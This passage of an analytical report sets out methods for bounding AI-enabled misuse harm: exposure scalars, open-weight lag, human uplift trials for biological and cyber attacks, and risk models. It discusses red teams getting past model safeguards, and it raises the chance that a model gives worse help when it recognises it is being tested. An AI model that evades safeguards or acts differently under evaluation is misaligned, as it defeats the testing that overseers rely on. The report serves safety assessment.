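The scalars for the filtered API are harder to accept. They fall from 0.60 for the least skilled actors to 0.45 for states, although skilled actors are presumably better at getting past filters. An assessor who wants an upper bound could use 0.60 for every tier, which raises the total only slightly, to $40.7 billion.

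The uniform 2.00 for open weights is also rough. Low-skilled criminals may struggle to run a large model themselves, but cheap open models let a group afford more attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack.

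The scalars also leave out defensive uses of AI, which supporters of open weights consider important. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (August 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Leaving out the defensive benefit is the cautious choice for an upper bound on harm, but it would bias a comparison of open and closed release.

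### The audit target

The exposure scalar can also show how well safeguards would have to work. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion of harm a year, a reference figure they take from a Californian law. The highest scalar that keeps harm below this level is

$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

or about 1.5% of public exposure. For a limit of $500 million, it is about 0.74%. They call these figures audit targets. A developer that relies on vetted access would have to show that its safeguards remove about 98.5% of the exposure.

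The 1.5% is an average weighted by harm, so excluding most people is not enough. If vetting kept out tiers 1 and 2 completely but left 10% of the exposure from tier 3, harm would be at least $1.8 billion a year, nearly twice the limit.

The paper's own total for vetted access, $0.32 billion, is about 0.5% of the public figure and easily meets the target. But Anterola and colleagues describe all the scalars as "uncited author priors", meaning that they chose the values themselves without a source or measurement. They warn that the result for vetted access is sensitive to that choice.

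The harm estimate for vetted access is sensitive to how well the safeguards other than vetting are assumed to work. For tier 1 under vetted access, A is 0.01 and the scalar is 0.001, so ignoring leakage, these other safeguards must cut exposure by a further factor of ten. The figures for tier 5 imply about the same. Under the filtered public API, however, safeguards cut exposure by only about half. If the other safeguards under vetted access were no better than those filters, harm would be about $1.8 billion, assuming the ten-fold cut was meant to apply to every tier. A developer can probably watch a few known customers more closely than millions of anonymous ones, which might justify the stronger assumption, but somebody would have to measure the effect.

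Measurements could replace the authors' priors. Auditors could estimate A by testing how often identity checks accept people they should reject and how often they miss faked documents or faces. For C, they would need the rate at which users get past the model's refusals and filters, and for D, the rate at which misuse gets past monitoring. T depends on usage limits and on how many accounts one actor can hold. Leakage requires the most varied evidence: rates of account takeover and insider misuse, a review of indirect purchasing, and an assessment of how well the developer protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues say that the existing data are scattered across standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and that some may not be public.

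Without those measurements, an assessor can still find out which assumption matters most. The tier 3 scalar for vetted access is a sensible place to start, because raising it from 0.009 to 0.047 would by itself bring the total to $1 billion. The conclusion about public access is much more robust. Even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the paper's range, a public API would add $13.6 billion in harm.

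### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting one model to vetted users does not stop another developer from publishing a model that can do the same things, and open models have not been far behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

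Epoch AI says the true gap could be longer than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

The lag seems similar or slightly longer for cyber attacks. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In internal tests, it had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber attacks when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

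A newer estimate, from October 2026, puts the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and a later model, GLM-5.3. Because its tests differ from those used for the earlier estimate, it does not show that the gap has widened since July. The gap looks smaller on some tests. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder network, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31.

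An average lag is a poor guide to how long open models will take to match a sudden jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one such jump, in which two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Open models might need more than seven months to catch up. For a bounding estimate, though, the assessor should use a short lag, because it means more exposure.

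The result can then depend mainly on the period chosen. Suppose a model is under vetted access and an equally capable open model appears after four months. By the paper's annual totals, the harm over the first three months is a quarter of $0.32 billion, or $0.08 billion. The harm over twelve months is about $91 billion, with four months at the vetted rate and eight at the open rate. If the open model appears after seven months instead, the twelve-month total is about $57 billion.

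Nearly all of that harm would come through the other developer's model. The assessor therefore has to separate the harm people could do with this model from the harm they could do with the same capability from any source. Restricting access to this model can limit the first but only delays the second. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk might not catch the open model either, since they do not so far cover open models, according to The Next Web.

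The $91 billion figure also excludes any benefit to defenders from the delay, although helping them is the reason for restricting access. How much they benefit depends on how fast their fixes reach users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers got GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

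### Selecting the bounding route

For each tier of actor, the assessor should assume the most exposed route she cannot rule out for the whole period of the assessment. Averaging the routes would understate the risk, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the easiest way in. She can rule out a route only if she has evidence that it is closed or if even a high estimate of the risk it adds is trivial, and the name of the developer's access programme does not count as evidence.

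Suppose a developer offers a model as capable as Mythos Preview to 300 vetted security firms, and one of them has built it into a product that anyone can buy, with filters similar to those on a public API. The assessor has no measurements, so she uses the scalars from Anterola and colleagues and adds her own assumptions about compromised accounts and theft.

| Route | Exposure relative to public API | Harm per year |
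|---|---|---|
| Vetted firms | 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Product that anyone can buy | 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Compromised accounts | 0.5% (assumed) | $0.34 billion |
| Stolen and published weights, with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year | 0.2% | $0.14 billion |

The product is the bounding route, so she should assess the model as if it were on a filtered public API. Suppose the developer then makes the firm remove the dangerous features, and tests confirm that they are gone. The three remaining routes are close in size and reach different people, so she adds them and gets about $0.8 billion a year. (The scalars for vetted firms may already include some leakage, in which case she has counted part of it twice. That is acceptable in an upper bound.)

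This total depends heavily on the chance of theft. If that chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, stolen weights alone would account for $1.36 billion a year.

She also has to decide how long the result will hold. If she assumes that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, she can use these routes only until four months after the first closed model with this capability came out. If a competitor released that first model three months ago, she has one month left. In a one-year assessment, she would use open weights as the bounding route for the remaining eleven months and report that exposure separately from the harm people could do with the developer's own model.

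## Testing with people who stand in for those actors

The assessor now knows which actors to assume and how they could reach the model, but not how often their attempts would succeed. She can't recruit real attackers, so she relies on tests with substitutes. In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt a safe version of part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare the results. In a red-team exercise, testers try to get past a model's safeguards, which shows how long the safeguards would delay an attacker.

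### Choosing cautious substitutes

For the measured success rate to be an upper bound, the substitutes need at least as much skill, time, money and motivation as the actors they represent, and tools at least as good. If they fall short on any of these, the rate could be too low.

To check this, the assessor needs precise definitions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives some as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. It defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, and an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. Righetti's minimum was a month, so his number of attempts doesn't match a success rate based on this definition.

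The hypothetical developer in this safety case hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors can't own shares in the company, because shareholders could profit from a release and might not try their hardest. They can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They can't legally use some methods that a criminal could, so experts use their judgement to adjust the results.

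Clymer and colleagues require the testers to be more competent than novices on average. A few novices could still be better than every tester and share what they find. Many more people will look for weaknesses after release than before it, so the developer in the example keeps its red team working for as long as the model is available.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless.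 The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, language models could have reduced the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or they could have more than doubled it.

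Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

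An assessor can compare the upper limit of 2.62 with the figure for Righetti's hypothetical future AI system, which makes a science graduate eleven times as likely to be able to make a virus. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices far less help. However, the limit applies to one task, and an attack involves many. If each of five successive steps became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 5.8 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the pooled estimate for completing the three core tasks was 1.32.

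The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop some real attackers. But the results could understate current risk, because models have improved since 2025 and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

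### Trials on paper and on screen

Most other trials stop at written plans or computer tasks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published an early example at RAND in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. With 15 teams, only a very large effect would have stood out, so the result doesn't show that the models gave no help. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

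Measured uplift can be much higher on computer tasks than in laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. For the parts of an attack done at a computer, a cautious assessor should therefore use the model's own score if it is higher, since a real attacker might simply follow the model's advice.

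Gupta and colleagues, mainly at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial in which 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a pre-release model and others a search engine. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model, so that the researchers could measure help with drafting and revising separately. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

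By the researchers' criteria, the model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat of the test.

An improvement counted as material only if, for both drafting and revising, it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and covered at least 10% of the rating scale. These rules protect against false alarms, but an assessor who wants an upper bound is more worried about missing a real effect. For chemical attacks, help with revising the operational side of a plan came close to the threshold but didn't count. The assessor should ask how large an uplift is still consistent with the results, rather than whether the trial proved uplift.

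The experts also estimated each plan's chance of success. The summary figures are a 23% chance of delivering the weapon for radiological attacks and 7% for biological attacks. Each figure is the lowest of several average ratings, but an upper bound on the risk would need the highest. All the ratings are predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

### What a trial without successes can exclude

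If 50 people attempt a task and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be well above zero. When the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 50 participants, the bound is about 5.8%, by the same calculation as for fifty years without an epidemic. If 10,000 people later made the same attempt, a 5.8% success rate would mean about 580 successes.

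| Participants, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound | Successes this allows in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The assessor can use the formula to work out how large a trial she needs. With 2,000 attempts a year and $5 million of damage per success, as in the earlier public release, annual harm stays below a $100 million limit only if P is below 1%. To show this, she would need about 300 participants, none of whom succeed. To show that P is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 participants with no successes, almost twenty times as many as took part in the laboratory trial.

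A few successes raise the bound further. Four successes out of 77 is a rate of 5.2%, but the same method gives an upper bound of about 11.5%. An assessor who used 5.2% in a bounding estimate would be treating the observed rate as the upper bound.

Small trials are also poor at detecting uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, and they calculated that at this rate their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

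### What an average hides

Even an accurate average success rate can understate the expected number of successes if a few people are much better than the rest and make more attempts. For example, a group of 1,000 actors might include 950 who make one attempt each and succeed 1% of the time, and 50 who make ten attempts each and succeed half the time. Together they would make 1,450 attempts and have about 260 expected successes. But the average success rate per person is only 3.45%, and multiplying it by 1,450 attempts gives 50 successes. A trial that picked 20 of these people at random would also have a 36% chance of including none of the best 50.

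Averages cause a similar problem when an attack has several steps. Suppose half the actors succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The actual average for the whole attack is 26%, because the actors who are good at one step are also good at the others.

Researchers can reveal some of this by publishing the full range of results. Zhang and colleagues show the scores of the top half of performers next to the overall average. Some people in the top half were just lucky, so it is better to sort participants into tiers before the trial by something that should predict success, such as training. An assessor can then estimate P for each tier of actor, if each tier has enough participants.

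### How volunteers differ from attackers

The calculation for a trial in which no one succeeds assumes that the participants are as likely to succeed as the actors. Neither of the two largest trials meets all the conditions for treating its participants as a cautious substitute for the actors, even when the actors are novices.

| | Novice as defined by Clymer and colleagues | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Planning trial by Gupta and colleagues |
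|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little or no relevant experience | At most two weeks in the laboratory | For most domains, a relevant course but no degree in the field |
| Time | More than two weeks | 156 hours over eight weeks | One or two days |
| Money | Less than $30,000 | Laboratory and materials supplied | A fictional $7,500, or $75,000 for nuclear plans |
| Motivation | Wants to cause large-scale harm | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Plays the part of an attacker |
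| Tools | Whatever a novice can get | Models without safety classifiers, and the internet | A pre-release model |

Selection could bias the results in either direction. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which probably makes them more reliable than most people who start planning an attack. But someone who wants to cause harm may persist long after a paid volunteer would lose interest. Most of the people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues received hourly pay with no reward for doing well. A larger trial wouldn't remove this bias if the researchers recruited the same sort of people.

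A deadline has a more predictable effect: it lowers the measured success rate, because the trial counts people who would have succeeded later as failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The 156 hours in the laboratory trial equal about four weeks of full-time work, roughly Righetti's minimum for a serious attempt, but some attackers would continue longer. An assessor who wants a bound should therefore raise the measured success rate to allow for the extra time.

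The model might also give worse help in a trial than in real use if it recognises that it is being tested, which would make the measured P too low. Clymer and colleagues respond that the test closely resembles real use, and that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. They wrote this in May 2025, and a developer would have to check it again for each more capable model. The model may be less likely to recognise a trial with people than an automated test, because participants ask the kinds of questions that real users ask. But it could still recognise the trial if dozens of participants paste in the same fictional scenario.

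### From novices to experts

A null result for novices is weak evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can notice when a model gives a wrong answer and know what to ask next, while novices may not. But experts have less to gain from basic instructions, so the trial can't show whether AI helps experts more or less than novices.

It can't settle the question for people in between, either. In Righetti's figures, science graduates add the most risk once AI is available. But the planning trial excluded anyone with a degree in the relevant field, and the laboratory trial anyone with much relevant laboratory experience.

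Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's test results, describes a trial in which PhD-level experts had four days to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Experts who had access to the model scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the average for those without it. In earlier trials, experts averaged 0.498 with Claude Opus 4 and 0.403 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic cautions that differences in conditions may explain some of the improvement.

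Before the trial, Anthropic had decided to treat a ratio above 2 as an important warning sign. The result was 1.97, which Anthropic published without a confidence interval. If each group had ten people and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.0, so the result would be no evidence that the true ratio was below 2.

The average score also doesn't show how many experts produced a workable protocol. If everyone scored about 0.67, probably nobody did. If a third scored 1.0 and the rest 0.5, the average would be the same, but a third would have written a complete protocol. Anthropic also counted critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable. Experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, so most of their protocols would probably have failed, but the best one might have worked.

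Later assessments leave similar gaps. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) criticises Anthropic for relying on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. If three experts attempted a task and all failed, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be 63%. Experts' detailed judgements can be more informative than a count of failures, but three people can't represent every kind of expert who might attempt an attack.

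No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a physical laboratory, so for now the assessor has to set P for the expert tiers by judgement. The novices' results are not a reason to set it low.

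## Estimating the risk of one deployment

People who misuse a model differ in skill and patience, and the model can change N, P and h, so an assessor can't estimate the risk of a deployment by multiplying the three factors just once. Clymer and colleagues account for this by sorting attempts by how long the actor keeps going. Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps, and Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from ten kinds of cybercrime.

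### How long actors keep trying

Clymer and colleagues assume that a model helps novices by saving them time, and that safeguards take some of that time back. Their "uplift model" combines two estimates. The time-cost curve gives the probability that an attempt succeeds, depending on how much time the actor puts in. The "willingness to pay" distribution gives the share of actors who would put in each amount of time. Together they give the risk:

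risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year (N in the earlier formula), D is the damage per success (h), p(t) is the time-cost curve and f(t) is the distribution of time. The integral is the average success rate, weighted by how many actors spend each amount of time. The uplift is the difference between this risk with the AI system and without it. (The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the world without AI contains the curve for an unprotected model. This looks like a misprint, since they define a separate curve for that world.)

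Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, of which 70% last two months and 30% last a whole year.

| | Two-month attempts | One-year attempts | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 14 | 6 | |
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.074 |
| Success rate with an unprotected model | 1% | 5% | 0.44 |
| Success rate with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 0.148 |

With safeguards, the expected number of successes per year is 14 × 0.002 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.148, or about one every seven years. Without AI, the same people would succeed 0.074 times a year, so the uplift, which is the difference, is 0.074. The unprotected model's uplift would be 0.366. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the safeguards cut the expected damage from uplift from $366 million to $74 million a year.

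The one-year attempts produce 81% of the successes when safeguards are in place, though they are 30% of the attempts. An assessor who assumed everyone gives up after two months would expect 0.04 successes a year instead of 0.148.

### What safeguards do to the curve

Experts estimate most of these inputs, with help from capability tests. The success rates with safeguards come from the red team, whose members record how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer doesn't ban them during the test, because bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it adds to their recorded time the delay a ban would have caused, based on a separate test of how long people take to regain access after a ban.

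Clymer and colleagues then shift the time-cost curve to the right:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An actor who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) days. The actor gets the same answers and has the same chance of success, but later.

In the example, suppose the novice spends two extra days getting past the safeguards for each day's worth of answers. After a year, he has the answers that an unprotected model would have given him in four months. If four months with the unprotected model gives him a 2% chance of success, a year with the safeguarded model does too. In a two-month attempt, he gets only 20 days' worth of answers and has a 0.2% chance of success.

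Applied literally, the formula can make a safeguarded model seem safer than no model. If safeguards added 29 days to the time needed to get each day's worth of answers, a year's effort would yield only 12 days' worth. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, so the formula would put this actor's chance of success at zero, even though it would be 1% without AI. In practice, the actor would give up on the model and use other sources. The assessor should therefore never let the success rate with safeguards fall below the rate without AI.

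Even that estimate may be too low, because the formula assumes that actors make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards. A sensible actor would ask the model only for what is easy to get from it and look elsewhere for the rest, which could work better than relying on either source alone.

The method works when an actor needs the model's help over days or weeks, because safeguards then have time to slow the actor down. Clymer and colleagues say that a safety case of this kind is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

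### When the model attracts more attempts

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say that all can be made conservative. One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires, while the number of attempts and the time people are willing to spend stay fixed.

To test this, suppose more people hear that the model is useful, and attempts rise from 20 a year to 60, with the same mix of short and long ones. With safeguards, expected successes rise from 0.148 to 0.444. The baseline is still 0.074, because the 40 extra attempts would not have happened without the model. The uplift is therefore 0.37, almost exactly what it was for the unprotected model with 20 attempts, so the extra attempts have cancelled the benefit of the safeguards.

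Raising *a* in the formula doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same *a* applies both with and without the model. If the assessor enters 60 for both, the baseline triples to 0.222 and the uplift is 0.222 instead of 0.37. A conservative estimate needs a high number of attempts with the model and a low number without it.

The result also depends on who the newcomers are. If all 40 extra attempts last only two months, they add 0.08 successes and the uplift is 0.154, which is much less than 0.37 but still twice the original figure.

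People may also become more persistent. If early progress with the model encourages half of the original 20 actors, instead of 30%, to continue for a year, the uplift nearly doubles to 0.146, even with no new actors. Safeguards could have the opposite effect, since people whose requests are constantly refused may give up sooner.

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They warn against relying on a safety case that depends heavily on the model's details, but also against making every input so cautious that evaluations are "crying wolf". The example suggests being most cautious about the number of attempts and the share of long ones, which a red team cannot measure.

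### Building an estimate from steps

Murray and colleagues separately estimate the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the success rate of each step and the damage. This lets them account for AI's effect on any of these, rather than assuming that AI changes risk only through its effect on time.

After choosing a scenario, assessors decide how finely to divide it into steps. Small steps are easier for experts to judge and to match with a capability test. But a detailed list of steps is more likely to leave out routes that an attacker might take. Experts who judge small steps may also each have a different attack in mind, so the steps together might not describe any attack that could really happen.

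For the baseline, they estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, and an expert in the field reviews the estimates. They tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer catching three planted errors is only weak evidence that reviewers would catch smaller mistakes.

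Baselines like this are getting harder to produce. Most of the data behind the cyber baselines date from before criminals used AI widely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that data on attacks made without AI will become scarcer. Databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, usually don't record whether AI played a part. An assessor who used recent crime figures as her baseline would include some of AI's effect in it, and so would underestimate the uplift. Eventually, assessors may be able to measure uplift only in trials with recruited participants.

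Next, Murray and colleagues choose indicators of what the AI system can do. They use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because these are cheap to run on every new model. For cyber attacks, they use Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, so experts have to use a model's technical skills to guess how much it would help with phishing.

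An indicator also stops working once models solve nearly all of its tasks, because further progress no longer changes the score. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench because models already scored about 93% on it.

### What the experts estimate

Murray and colleagues use expert estimates to link benchmark scores to risk. They ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, which gives a curve from benchmark score to each factor in the risk model.

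Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for steps at which attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time. That makes little difference for one step. But if AI made three such steps in an attack certain to succeed, the overall success rate could rise by as much as 63%. An assessor who wants an upper bound can set the success rates for those steps to 100%.

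In the cyber report by Murray and colleagues, the language models that stood in for security experts gave probabilities close to those of human experts. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the models predicted less uplift and expressed less uncertainty than the human experts did, and both differences would make an upper bound too low.

### From steps to a range of outcomes

Murray and colleagues combine the steps with logical gates. An AND gate applies when the attacker needs every step to succeed, and it multiplies the probabilities of success. An OR gate applies when any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all. It multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one. A "CHOICE" gate applies when trying one method rules out the others.

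Suppose an extortionist can get into a company's network through a deceptive email, which works 30% of the time, or a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If he can try both, his chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If he can try only one, it is at most 30%. He must then take control of important systems (a 50% chance) and get the victim to pay (a 40% chance). If he can try both ways in, the whole attack succeeds 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8.8% of the time. A model that raises the emails' success rate to 50% would raise this total to 12%.

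The OR calculation assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently. If a well-defended company tends to stop both, the true chance of getting in is below 44%. For the AND gate, assuming independence would make the result too low, because an attacker who passes one step is probably skilled enough to pass the next. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded.

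They also make no allowance for methods that nobody listed, and an upper bound should include one. If unlisted methods have a 5% chance of working, the chance of getting in rises from 44% to about 47%.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for every input and calculates the yearly harm. The assessor can then choose how cautious the total should be by using the average of the runs, or the level that harm exceeds in only 5% of them. She doesn't have to set every factor high, which would exaggerate the total. In each run, Murray and colleagues take all the values from the same expert, so that one person's high estimates stay together.

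The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values, but not how much harm might vary from year to year by chance. Murray and colleagues say they probably underestimate the total where a few rare events could do far more damage than the rest, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

### Why attempts and success belong together

Choosing N and P independently can make a simulation wrong even when both values are sensible, because easier attacks tend to attract more attempts.

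For the novices, suppose there is an 80% chance that the safeguards hold all year. If they do, novices make 20 attempts, which succeed at the average rate for the safeguarded model. There is also a 20% chance that the safeguards fail from the start of the year and that news of this spreads. In that case, novices make 60 attempts, which succeed at the rate for the unprotected model.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
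|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Attempts | 20 | 60 |
| Average success rate | 0.74% | 2.2% |
| Expected successes | 0.148 | 1.32 |

The overall expectation is 0.8 × 0.148 + 0.2 × 1.32, or 0.38 successes a year. If the assessor samples N and P separately, their averages are 28 attempts and 1.03%, and she gets only 0.29. The difference is the covariance of N and P, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

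average of (N × P) = average N × average P + covariance of N and P

The error is larger for a cautious estimate, such as the number of expected successes that only 5% of runs exceed. N and P should both be high in 20% of runs, but if she samples them separately, this happens in only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Her estimate is then 0.444, which comes from pairing 60 attempts with working safeguards. Joint sampling gives 1.32, about three times as high.

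The assessor can fix this by first sampling the cause, here whether the safeguards hold, and then drawing N and P from the values that fit that outcome. Murray and colleagues do part of this, because their experts estimate both the number of actors and the success rates for the same level of AI capability. They describe ways to add other links between the two, such as the publicity in this example, but left them out of their first models for simplicity.

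N and P sometimes move in opposite directions. Newcomers are often less skilled than existing attackers, so the average success rate falls as N rises, and defenders may respond to a wave of attacks by improving their security. Sampling N and P separately would then overstate the risk. Making a separate estimate for each tier of actor accounts for the difference in skill. To account for the defenders' response, the assessor needs evidence that they would react quickly enough to matter.

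### Results for nine kinds of cyber attack

Murray and colleagues applied their method to the nine cyber scenarios described earlier. In seven, the best AI systems available at the time, in 2025, raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every benchmark task. Now that models solve nearly all of Cybench, the 2025 figures probably understate current uplift.

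The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contributed to the increases, in proportions that differed between scenarios. An assessor who measures only how much a model improves the success rate could therefore miss much of the uplift. Among the steps of an attack, AI seemed to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage, though its effect on each step varied a lot.

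These results describe a model without safeguards, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to any dangerous capabilities the model has. To apply the results to a deployment, the assessor has to adjust for its safeguards, either by shifting the success rates, as Clymer and colleagues do, or by using an exposure scalar.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree. The comparisons between scenarios may be more reliable than the totals, although most of the comparisons also depend on language models' estimates.

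### Adding up cybercrime

Nine detailed scenarios don't cover all cybercrime, so their total would be too low. Anterola and colleagues instead start with an estimate of the cost of all cybercrime, divide it among ten kinds of attack, and ask how much AI would add to each.

The starting figure for global cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The paper scales up surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world, and adds global spending on cyber security. The figure is too low in that it leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. But security spending doesn't rise automatically with each successful attack, so treating the whole sum as damage from successful attacks overstates the average cost of one.

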